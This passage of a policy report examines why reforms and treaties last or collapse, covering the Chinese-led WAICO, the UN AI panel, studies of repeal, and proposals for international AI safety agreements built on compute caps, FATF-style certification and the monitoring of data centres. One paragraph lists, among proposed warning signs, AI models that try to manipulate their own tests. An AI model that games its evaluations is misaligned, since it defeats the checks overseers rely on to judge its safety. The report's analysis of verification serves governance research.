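China proposed an international AI organisation in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters in the city. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua (*29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Brazil, Serbia and Cuba also signed (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*), but no major Western democracy did.

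Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed the agreement on 31 July, and the number of signatories has since reached 38. China was the first to ratify it, in November, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports. Russia's government accepted it by a decree that took effect on 26 November.

WAICO is meant to help members share AI technology, coordinate national strategies, run joint research and training, and bring AI into industry and medicine, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), a Russian business news report. Safe AI is among its stated aims, but the official announcements mention no safety rule that members must adopt. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes the organisation as an infrastructure and training initiative for developing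 countries.

In DigiChina's *Forum*, Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, calls WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI systems. She adds that China's earlier attempts to set up technology organisations were not especially successful, but that this offer is more attractive than most.

In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (2026), James Görgen, an adviser in Brazil's development ministry, argues for WAICO. He says American AI governance relies on executive power and on plans written by company heads, with no treaty or vote, whereas WAICO gives countries outside the two AI powers a place in the discussion. He has a fair point about who takes part, but WAICO does not anchor safety rules, because a member that repealed its AI law would break no announced commitment.

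China could in theory make its help with models and computing power depend on safety rules, much as the EU made membership depend on reforms. There are faint signs of interest in safety. At the Shanghai conference Xi spoke publicly, apparently for the first time, about the risk of losing control of AI, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to DigiChina. At the organisation's first summit, in Beijing in November, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics but also argued for fair and affordable access to AI and against technology restrictions (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*).

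### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual summary of the evidence. They are not allowed to tell governments what to do, and military AI is outside their mandate. The assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

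At the first dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, most countries called for cooperation and for narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that only the United States pushed back. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China strongly supported a global framework. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* notes that the leaders of the American frontier AI companies did not attend.

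A scientific panel can strengthen a treaty, as ozone research did for the Montreal Protocol. But the AI panel has no binding schedule to influence, so its findings can affect domestic rules only if campaigners, judges or legislators take them up.

### Scoring the agreements

The scores below run from 0 (none) to 2 (strong) and are judgements based on the terms described above. For exit, 0 means a state can stop taking part at any time, 1 means it must give some months' notice, and 2 means it must give at least a year's notice. The official announcements about WAICO do not describe how a member leaves, so it has no score for exit. The ozone and landmine treaties are included for comparison.

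| Agreement | Binding force | Checking | Penalty | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 1 (treaty, not yet in force) | 1 (members report on themselves) | 0 | 1 (about three months) |
| Summit declarations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| US–China incident channel and dialogue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| US–China understanding on military AI | 0 (unwritten) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WAICO | 1 (treaty, no safety duties announced) | 0 | 0 | – |
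| UN panel and dialogue | 0 | 0 (reviews science, not compliance) | 0 | 0 |
| Landmine treaty | 2 | 1 (yearly reports, possible missions) | 0 | 1 (six months) |
| Montreal Protocol | 2 | 2 (trade records and air samples) | 2 (trade limits) | 2 (one year) |

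## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table covers the main reforms from the sections on American laws, banks, carbon, courts, trade, ozone and landmines. The AI rules are too recent to include. For the courts in Hungary and Poland, the years run from EU entry in 2004.

| Reform | Champion | Broad consensus | External anchor | New interests | After about five years | After ten or more years |
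|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline deregulation, 1978 | Kahn, Kennedy | Yes | None | Surviving airlines | In force, regulator about to close | In force, competition weaker at hubs |
| American tax reform, 1986 | Reagan, Baker, Bradley | At passage | None | Few | Top rate already raised | Bargain mostly undone |
| American farm law, 1996 | Roberts | At passage | WTO limit, too high to matter | None | Emergency payments every year | Reversed in 2002 |
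| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Dodd, Frank, Warren | No | Basel accords, no penalty | Few | Over a third of rules unfinished | Looser for mid-sized banks, little consumer enforcement |
| British Climate Change Act, 2008 | Cameron, May | Until 2025 | Weak | Low-carbon companies | In force | In force with a tougher target, repeal pledged |
| Australian carbon price, 2011 | Gillard | No | Planned link to EU scheme | Few | Repealed in 2014 | Partly replaced in 2023 |
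| Romanian anti-corruption directorate, 2002 | Macovei, Kovesi | No | EU entry, then monitoring | Prosecutors, an anti-corruption party | Stronger | Survives, effect on corruption unclear |
| Hungarian courts, 2004 | None prominent | Until 2010 | EU entry, later EU funds | Few | Independent | Under political control, reforms began in 2026 |
| Polish courts, 2004 | None prominent | Until 2015 | EU entry, later EU funds | Few | Independent | Under political control, then disputed |
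| Mexican tariff cuts, 1994 | Salinas | Partial | NAFTA, strong | Exporters, foreign investors | Kept for treaty partners | Kept for treaty partners |
| Mexican energy reform, 2013 | Peña Nieto | Two parties | USMCA, weak | Private energy companies | Oil auctions stopped | Largely reversed |
| Mexican competition and telecoms regulators, 2013 | Peña Nieto | At passage | USMCA clauses | Few | In place | Replaced by less independent bodies |
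| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | None decisive | Yes | Trade limits, strong | Makers of substitutes | Tightened | Tightened again |
| American HFC limits, 2020 | None decisive | Mostly | Trade limits from 2033 | Makers of newer refrigerants | National cuts kept, equipment rules loosened | Too early |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | Axworthy | Yes | No penalty | Few | In force | Five members left in 2025–26 |

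New interests created by a reform match the outcomes better than any other support. Airline deregulation, Mexico's tariff cuts and the ozone rules all left rich companies with a lot to lose from a reversal, and all three lasted, as Patashnik's explanation predicts. Mexico's energy reform is an exception. Private generators had invested under the new rules and went to court to defend them, but they only delayed the reversal. Knowing the outcomes in advance probably makes the match in this column look closer than it is, too.

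### Did reforms outlast their champions?

Five of the reforms depended heavily on one person. The farm law, the Australian carbon price and Mexico's energy reform began to fail within two years after their champions left. But Romania's directorate still brings cases 19 years after Macovei lost her post, and Mexico's tariff cuts have lasted more than three decades since Salinas left office.

Macovei and Salinas both left behind something their successors could not easily remove. The prosecutor Macovei chose ran the directorate for another five years, and NAFTA fixed dates for tariff cuts up to 2008. Peña Nieto wrote his reform into the constitution, which should have given it similar protection. The August 2026 review for Transparency International lists constitutional entrenchment among the things that help a reform survive. In Mexico, entrenchment held off the full reversal for about 11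 years, until Morena could assemble two thirds of both chambers, but Hungary's Fidesz won a two-thirds majority in a single election.

A champion who stays in office also isn't enough to make a reform last. Warren has been in the Senate since 2013, and Rostenkowski still chaired the House tax committee when Congress raised the tax rates set in 1986.

Gillard and Peña Nieto left office as their parties were losing power, so their cases don't show whether losing a champion matters apart from a change of government. Roberts's case is more informative because Republicans kept the House after he moved to the Senate, and the farm law still failed once prices fell.

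### Consensus before and after it broke

The size of the majority that passed a reform was a poor guide to whether it would last. Both parties voted for the tax reform and the farm law, and Congress later undid much of each. Britain's cross-party consensus protected the Climate Change Act better because it lasted about 17 years. During that time ministers weakened individual climate policies but left the Act alone. Since the consensus broke, the Act has stayed fully in force, and Parliament has approved another carbon budget under it. But whether the Act survives now depends on who wins the next election.

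A consensus offers little protection if the next government comes from outside it. Mexico's energy reform had the support of the PRI and the PAN, which between them had held the presidency for more than 80 years, but Morena, which was outside that consensus, won the next presidential election. In Britain, Reform UK broke the consensus without winning a general election.

Political parties that agree on a rule can also change their minds together. The parliaments of Finland, Lithuania and Poland voted by huge majorities to leave the landmine treaty. Agreement among the parties probably sped up these exits, because no large party had a reason to delay them.

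How a legislature reaches agreement may also affect how long a law lasts. Whyman (2016), in *The roots of legislative durability*, traced the lifespan of all 268,935 provisions of American federal law passed between 1789 and 2012. Congress had deliberated at length on the most durable provisions, usually in several committees, and had voted on them before the last moments of a session. Durable laws also tended to leave out unrelated clauses. Britain's net zero target fits this pattern, since the Commons approved it after a short debate and it was the first part of the climate framework that Badenoch abandoned. However, lawmakers may spend longer on laws that already have solid support, so the debate itself may not be the reason they last.

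*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan 2008) seems to point the other way. It found that Congress was more likely to amend significant American laws if they were written under divided government or at a time when the House and Senate were ideologically far apart. Strong, unified coalitions could entrench the policies they wanted. On this account, a compromise between opponents leaves each side with something it would like to change.

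The two findings are compatible, because a united majority can debate a bill for months and a divided Congress can rush a compromise through. The outcomes they measure also differ. Maltzman and Shipan counted amendments that strengthened a law along with those that weakened it. By that measure the Montreal Protocol, which its members have tightened repeatedly, would look unstable.

### Which anchors raised the price of reversal

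The effective anchors let outsiders withhold something the country wanted, such as trade, EU membership or EU money. Most of the others failed because they had no penalty, like the landmine treaty and the Paris Agreement, or because nobody applied the penalty they had. For example, Hungary and Poland shielded each other from Article 7 of the EU treaty, and neither the United States nor Canada requested a panel on Mexico's energy policy.

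Neither the Basel accords nor EU monitoring in Romania carried a serious penalty, but both helped people who were already working for reform.

### Repeals and programme deaths in larger samples

Several studies of American law avoid relying on famous cases by counting every case of a given kind. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. The University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports high rates of cuts, alterations and closures, and says these became more common when control of Congress changed parties. Closures spiked in 1981, the first year of Ronald Reagan's presidency.

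Outright repeal of a major law is much rarer. Birkhead and Ragusa (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, searched for every major repeal from 1877 to 2012 and found 89, about 1.3 per two-year Congress. The two counts differ partly because a programme can close without being repealed, when its funding ends or Congress merges it into another one. Governments also delayed, loosened or stopped enforcing more of the reforms in the table than they repealed.

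To explain when repeals happen, Birkhead and Ragusa used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. They asked what raised a law's risk of repeal in each period after it passed. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) sets out the results:

- Repeals were most likely when the majority party was ideologically united and had recently returned from a long time in the minority.
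- The two conditions reinforced each other. For the Republicans who took Congress in 1995 after decades in the minority, the model linked a one-standard-deviation rise in unity to a 208 per cent rise in the probability of repeal. For a majority that had controlled both chambers for the past decade, greater unity made no difference.
- Repeals were less likely when the House and Senate were far apart.
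- Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war ended.

The fate of the 1986 reform fits the finding that tax laws are vulnerable. Several reversals outside the United States also fit the finding about newly returned majorities. Abbott's coalition had been out of power for six years when it won in 2013, Fidesz and PiS had each been out for eight, and Morena had never governed before 2018. The landmine exits do not fit that finding, because they had nothing to do with a change of government.

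Ragusa (2025), in *Undoing Past Policies*, explains why laws are hard to repeal. Lawmakers writing a new bill can trade clauses until they have a majority, whereas a repeal is close to a take-it-or-leave-it choice between the current law and the one before it. Among all bills introduced in Congress over 60 years, repeals were less likely to pass either chamber than amendments, reauthorisations, spending bills or new laws. He also found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they work badly.

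Ragusa finds that the risk of repeal is highest in a law's first ten years, then drops sharply as groups organise around the law. The cases suggest that ten quiet years give less protection elsewhere. The Conservatives helped pass the British Act and promised to repeal it 17 years later, and the first countries left the landmine treaty more than 25 years after it took effect.

Ragusa also made a prediction that tests the idea of new interests. He thought the Inflation Reduction Act, President Biden's 2022 law subsidising clean energy, had a good chance of surviving the Republican Congress elected in 2024. Companies stood to lose billions, and 18 House Republicans whose districts benefited had asked the Speaker not to repeal the energy tax credits "prematurely". In July 2025 Congress ended or shortened many of those credits but did not repeal the whole law. Ragusa had noted that Congress can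 undo a law by amending or defunding it, but the result shows that local beneficiaries can fail to protect even the part of a law that pays them.

### When fading attention helps a reform

*How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?*, a study of state referendums by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, challenges the idea that reforms weaken when the public stops watching. He traced more than 800 American state policies since 1900 that voters had passed or rejected by 2.5 percentage points or less. The result of such a close vote is nearly a matter of chance, so the policies that barely passed should resemble those that barely failed in most other ways, and any later difference between the two groups is probably due to the vote. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

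After 100 years, just under 80 per cent of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that had barely failed. The gap narrowed mostly in the first few decades. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies build their own support or that voters change their minds in response to them. His data best fit the explanation that interest peaks around the vote and then falls, so few people try to reopen the question. Policies that affected more people directly, or that had received more news coverage beforehand, lasted less well.

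This is hard to reconcile with the theory of policy feedback, at least for ordinary state laws. The study has two limits. It records whether a policy or some version of it is in force, so it would count an agency with no staff or a rule that officials ignore as surviving. And for taxes and acts of Congress, where lawmakers can bargain over the details, he found signs that failed proposals often pass later in a weaker form.

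Fading attention may therefore protect the text of a law, since few politicians will put effort into repealing something voters have forgotten. But it also helps companies weaken the law's application, as the banks did after 2010.

### What 3,590 reform attempts measure

The largest international dataset tracks whether reforms pass. *How Reform Happens* (Djankov, Glaeser and Shleifer, 2026) covers 3,590 attempts at regulatory reform in 189 countries between 2005 and 2022. The attempts concerned starting a business, labour rules, paying taxes, protecting minority shareholders, enforcing contracts and insolvency. An attempt enters the data once an official body proposes it, so the study includes reforms that failed. About 80 per cent of attempts succeeded, according to slides on an earlier draft, *Comments on Djankov, Glaeser, and Shleifer* (Yuchtman, 2025).

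In their model, a reform must get past N veto points, such as a cabinet, a parliament or a court. It creates L losers, and the reformer compensates a share q of them. Each veto point rejects the reform with probability φ(1 − q)L, where φ is the influence of each uncompensated loser. The chance of passing is therefore

[1 − φ(1 − q)L]^N.

In an invented example, φL is 0.3 and the reformer compensates half the losers, so each veto point blocks the reform with probability 0.15. The reform then passes 85 per cent of the time with one veto point and 61 per cent of the time with three. The data broadly fit this pattern. In rich countries, 95 per cent of technological reforms, such as online tax filing, went through, compared with 80 per cent of reforms that needed a new law.

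Veto points should also protect a reform after it passes, because a repeal bill has to get past similar bodies, as Poland's blocked court bills show. But the model covers reforms only until they pass. It treats compensation as a way to get a reform approved, which does little to explain later support. Australian households, for example, kept the tax cuts that compensated them for the carbon price even after Parliament abolished the price.

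Djankov and his co-authors count a reform as successful if it enters into force, and as a failure if a new government quickly repeals it or a constitutional court strikes it down. A reform that survived for eight years before repeal therefore counts as a success. The study finds that a country's regulations usually become more market-friendly after a successful reform, though least so for labour rules. It does not show how long this effect lasts.

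### Treaties and the selection problem

In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the broadest review of whether treaties work. Across 224 studies, they found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. Their 2016 protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, included plans to compare treaties by subject and enforcement mechanism, so they are less likely to have found this pattern by searching through the results.

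The review also found that successful treaties seemed to work more by changing norms than through long legal processes. Enforcement was the main feature negotiators could change to make other treaties more effective, according to a summary in *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*. The contrast between the ozone and landmine treaties is consistent with this. But trade treaties may score well partly because researchers can measure trade more easily than security or human rights. The review assessed whether treaties achieved their aims, and a treaty can do that without preventing a later repeal at home.

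All such comparisons face a selection problem, because states choose which treaties to sign and help write them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that high compliance reveals very little about what a treaty achieved, because states often write treaties that ask them to do little more than they would have done anyway. They accepted earlier findings that states mostly obey regulatory treaties even with little enforcement, but rejected the conclusion many scholars had drawn, that enforcement was unimportant. A treaty that requires real sacrifice gives its members more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement.

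Raw compliance figures can greatly overstate a treaty's effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 60 of 100 countries would keep a rule with or without a treaty, and 54 of them join a treaty on it. Six of the other 40 also join, and two of those six obey the rule because of the treaty. Compliance is then 93 per cent among members (56 of 60) and 15 per cent among non-members (6 of 40). The gap is 78 percentage points, but the treaty has changed the behaviour of only two countries.

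Some of the cases plainly have this selection problem, including the ozone rules in the United States and the landmine treaty in countries that never expected to use mines. The bias can also run the other way, as with Salinas, who apparently wanted NAFTA because he feared reversal. Tang and Wei tried to correct for selection. The early studies of backsliding in new EU members ended before the largest reversals.

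The most useful evidence comes from governments whose interests changed after they had made the commitment.

| Government | Why it wanted to break or leave | What outsiders could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1995 | Currency collapse | Raise tariffs in return | Raised tariffs only on countries outside its trade agreements |
| Russia, 1995 | Could not end CFC production in time | Limit trade and attach conditions to aid | Closed its factories nearly five years late |
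| Poland, 2018 | Wanted control of the Supreme Court | Go to court, with fines to follow | Reversed the change within weeks |
| Mexico, 2021–24 | Wanted state control of electricity | Request a panel, which nobody did | Reversed the energy reform |
| United States, 2017 and 2025 | Opposed the Paris Agreement | Nothing | Left twice |
| Five neighbours of Russia, 2025 | Feared invasion | Nothing | Left the landmine treaty |

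The commitments held, at least in part, where outsiders were able and willing to impose penalties, although Poland's government found other ways to control judges. The comparison is rough because Russia's neighbours had far more at stake than Mexico did in 1995, and even trade penalties might not have kept them in the treaty.

### What these cases cannot show

The seven groups of cases are not a random sample, and the larger American studies only partly make up for that. The studies count repeals and closures, but nobody has a comparable count of rules that remain law without being enforced.

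The cases also cannot show the separate effect of each support. Four supports, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and the table has only 15 reforms. Several are closely related, since three come from Mexico and three concern new EU members. The supports also tend to appear in reforms that were easy to keep, such as the ozone rules and airline deregulation, which might have lasted with less help.

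Nearly all the cases come from democracies with competitive elections, where a reform's opponents can hope to win office. The table provides little evidence about one-party states, where a reform may depend on a few leaders and outsiders may not learn that officials have stopped enforcing it.

Most of these reforms are still in effect, so the outcomes in the table may change. As recently as 2024, no member had left the landmine treaty, and both main British parties supported the country's climate law.

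## Whether a treaty could hold AI safety rules in place

No AI agreement so far penalizes a member for leaving, and the commitments in the earlier cases held mainly where outsiders were able and willing to impose penalties. Researchers and former officials have proposed stronger arrangements, from a ban on training more powerful models to a group of countries that trade AI technology only with states that regulate it. Whether any of them could protect a domestic safety rule depends on its terms and, since most leading developers are American, on how American law treats international commitments.

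### What an AI treaty would need

Judging by the ozone, trade and landmine agreements, a treaty would need six features to act as an external anchor:

1. Outsiders can detect a breach. Air samples exposed illegal CFC production in China, but an unaudited AI model leaves nothing in the air. Inspectors would need company records, chip sales, electricity data and informants.
2. Leaving is costly. The other members must control something the departing state wants, such as advanced chips, the machines that make them, or customers.
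3. Some companies at home gain from staying. Auditing firms would, and so might developers that sell abroad and have already paid to comply.
4. National law contains the duty. A government that leaves the treaty must then also get a repeal through its legislature.
5. Exit is slow. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, goes on protecting existing investments for 20 years after a member leaves, and investors kept suing Italy after it left in 2016. An AI treaty could likewise keep its duties in force for any model that a company trained while its country was a member.
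6. Members can amend technical rules quickly. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments take about six months to bind members, which is fast for a treaty but may be slow for AI.

Some of these features conflict. Governments join treaties more readily if they can leave easily, as Helfer argued about exit clauses in general, and a legislature that accepts fast amendment agrees to duties it has not yet seen.

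### What American law allows

Under the American constitution a treaty ranks equally with an act of Congress, and when the two conflict, courts apply the later one. In 1888 Congress barred Chinese labourers who had left the United States from coming back, although treaties with China protected their right to return. The Supreme Court upheld the law the next year. In such cases the United States is still in breach of its obligations to the other country.

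Congress can override a treaty, but it usually has to do so openly, because judges read a statute as compatible with a treaty wherever the wording allows. In 1988 a federal judge refused to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's mission to the United Nations under a new anti-terrorism law, because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to override the agreement on the UN's headquarters.

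A treaty may also have no direct force in domestic law. In a 2008 case about a Mexican prisoner in Texas, the Supreme Court held that some treaty obligations bind American courts only after Congress passes a law to carry them out. A treaty requiring AI audits would almost certainly need such a law, and a later Congress could repeal it.

In practice, presidents can leave treaties without Congress's consent. Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, and when members of Congress sued, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding whether he had the power. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. When Trump left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, his administration disregarded a law requiring 120 days' notice. The law against leaving NATO without Congress's consent is stricter, but a president might disregard that too.

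Congress can better protect an audit rule by writing the duty into a statute that does not depend on treaty membership, so that the duty continues if a president withdraws from the treaty. It can also let state attorneys general enforce the duty, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have done.

A formal treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate, but Congress approved NAFTA as ordinary legislation, with simple majorities in both chambers. It could approve an AI agreement the same way.

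### Audits with and without a treaty

Suppose Congress has required outside audits of frontier models, and a few years later a new government considers repealing the requirement. No such federal law exists yet. On 3 December 2026, the six companies that had signed the voluntary White House accord promised to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state news outlet Sputnik that quotes a White House statement.

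In the earlier calculation, repeal is worthwhile if G > K + q × L. Here the gain G includes faster releases and the developers' goodwill. A treaty can add the foreign penalty L, but it can also change G. One reason to drop audits is that foreign competitors don't have to undergo them. That reason weakens if competitors accept the same audits and grows stronger if they seem to be cheating.

These numbers are invented:

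| Situation | G | K | q | L | K + qL | Does repeal pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| Treaty with reports but no trade penalty | 10 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Treaty that ties AI trade to audits, and rivals comply | 8 | 6 | 0.3 | 20 | 12 | No |
| Same treaty, but a rival seems to be cheating | 16 | 6 | 0.3 | 20 | 12 | Yes |
| Same treaty, but the government keeps the law and lets audits become a formality | 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 20 | 3 | Yes |

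K is higher in the third row because developers with foreign customers now oppose repeal. The audits survive as long as the chance of a penalty is above (8 − 6) / 20 = 0.1. Once a rival seems to be cheating, the chance has to be above (16 − 6) / 20 = 0.5. Suspicion can therefore undo the rule even if the rival is complying, so a treaty needs to reassure its members as well as catch cheats.

For the United States, even a chance of 0.1 may be too high. Other governments did almost nothing when the country delayed the Basel bank rules, and Mexico chose not to retaliate against its 2025 tariffs.

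The problem in the last row is harder to fix. A government that wants to please developers can approve lenient auditors without changing the statute, and foreign governments would find that much harder to prove than a repeal.

### Two proposals to limit computing power

The most ambitious proposals regulate the amount of computation that developers use to train a model, because chips are easier to count than software. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Auditors would examine any model trained with more than a threshold amount of computation, along with the developer's information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

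Advocates disagree widely about where to put such a threshold. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) suggested 10²¹ calculations, while the campaign group PauseAI suggested 10²⁵, or 10,000 times as many. California's law and the FRONTIER Act use 10²⁶.

A more serious problem is that auditors do not yet have reliable tests. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to a test's wording can significantly change a model's results, and that Britain's institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. An institute with the power to pause a company would therefore often have to act on disputed evidence, and its decision would depend on who must prove what. Miotti and Wasil want developers to show that a model is safe. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous,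 such as a controlled trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, has drafted a much stricter agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its members would:

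- ban any training run above 10²⁴ calculations, and approve and monitor runs above 10²²;
- move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities;
- restrict research that would make general AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify;
- respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions first, and then, if necessary, with action to disrupt the project.

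People could keep using existing models. But developers could not legally repeat a training run as large as the one for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations.

The MIRI draft covers detection and penalties more thoroughly than any other proposal. It has the opposite weakness to the Council of Europe's convention, because it would require so much that members would have strong reasons to cheat or leave. Few companies would have an interest in defending it, since the largest developers would lose their main business. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

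### How the Financial Action Task Force lists countries

A third proposal is modeled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering. FATF began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to follow its 40 recommendations on how governments should stop criminals from using the financial system, according to RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026). FATF has no treaty and does not inspect banks.

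Experts from other governments first assess a country's laws and how well they work, in a "mutual evaluation". If they find serious gaps, FATF can put the country on its grey list, and the country commits to an action plan with deadlines. FATF visits the country to check the results before taking it off the list. Countries with the worst failings go on the blacklist. FATF asks governments to apply extra checks to dealings with them and, in the most serious cases, countermeasures.

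In June 2026 FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to its grey list and removed Namibia and Algeria, according to the US Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). In October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* reports that Iran, North Korea and Myanmar were still on the blacklist, and that FATF wanted countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

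The grey list's formal consequences are mild. FATF does not tell banks to apply extra checks to every customer with a link to a listed country. The main harm comes from banks that avoid risky countries altogether because they fear huge fines or losing the partners they need for dollar payments. Listing can deter investment and make banking more expensive. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP.

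The threat has worked on some large countries. Russia was on FATF's first blacklist in 2000. It passed a law against money laundering in 2001, came off the list in 2002 and joined FATF in 2003.

### Certifying states for trade in AI

Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance initiative at Oxford, sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI for now. In a December 2026 article for *Foreign Affairs*, he proposes an AI standards body modeled on the FATF, which a summit or a meeting of ministers could create within months. Its standards could ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety evaluations, and allow AI systems to build their successors only under strict supervision. Governments would write the standards into their own laws.

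The body would certify countries, as *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed. Members would trade AI technology only with states that met the standards. The Netherlands could refuse to export its lithography machines (which print circuits onto chips) to a country that fell short, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would report suspicious activity much as banks do.

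The plan depends heavily on those cloud companies. FATF's lists are effective because thousands of banks cut their own risks without waiting for a government to decide on a penalty, which makes q high. An AI listing might work the same way if cloud and chip companies faced fines like those banks face. But the fines banks fear most come from American regulators, who are unlikely to punish banks or cloud companies for dealing with the United States.

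Trager thinks compliance would be easy to check, because anyone can read a country's laws to see whether companies must report AI incidents. Reading the laws would reveal a repeal, but not whether a regulator had stopped enforcing them, as the American consumer bureau largely has. For this reason, FATF had to start assessing effectiveness as well as legislation, and its evaluations are slow.

FATF's record with the United States shows the limits of the model, because outside pressure helped to create a rule but did not protect it. In 2016 FATF criticised the country for letting people own companies anonymously. Congress responded in January 2021 with a law requiring companies to tell the Treasury who owned them. In March 2025 the Trump administration exempted American companies, which were nearly all of those the law covered. FATF has not put the United States on either list.

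### Would Washington and Beijing take part?

The Trump administration opposes working with international bodies on AI frameworks, though Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw possible benefits in coordinating with allies on some security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, made the fullest case for staying out of such treaties, arguing that binding limits would let rivals catch up with American companies and that authoritarian states would sign and then cheat. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* extends the concern about cheating to both sides, asking whether either would accept a freeze if it couldn't confirm that the other was complying.

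Wagman (2026), a former chair of FATF's risk group, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two governments need to agree only about catastrophic risks. They would agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate how fast AI may advance. These signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or models that try to manipulate their own tests. When the signs appeared, developers would slow or pause specified steps. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly".

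McBride and Thierer's claim that such agreements "will never bind illiberal nations" is too strong. China closed the illegal CFC workshops, and Russia rewrote its money-laundering law. But neither had to give up anything it considered vital, whereas many officials in Washington and Beijing see AI as the basis of future military power.

Other countries could start without them. In September 2026 the Dutch government published a call by the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU countries to admit AI products to their markets only after testing and independent audits (PYMNTS, *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, 2026).

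Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to build such a group, a "coalition of the willing" on AI regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He hopes for a pact at the Manchester summit in November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, notes that he would need American and Chinese approval and that few people know what form the pact would take.

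A coalition without the two AI powers could not stop a dangerous project in either country. It could still protect its members' rules, and foreign developers would have a reason to keep undergoing audits even if their own government stopped requiring them. The members would have to withstand American retaliation, and the Trump administration has used tariffs freely against its allies.

### Checking software and hidden computers

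McBride and Thierer also doubt that anyone could verify compliance with an AI treaty. A nuclear programme needs rare materials and large plants, but checking an AI model would probably require access to its code and data, which companies and governments guard closely.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could monitor known data centres and track new chips, because very few companies make the essential parts. Hidden sites are much harder to find. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100 chips, by its large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same sort of chillers as a hotel or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a shipping container.

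The table compares visibility with the time each site would need to reach two thresholds. The times are rough estimates based on each chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed.

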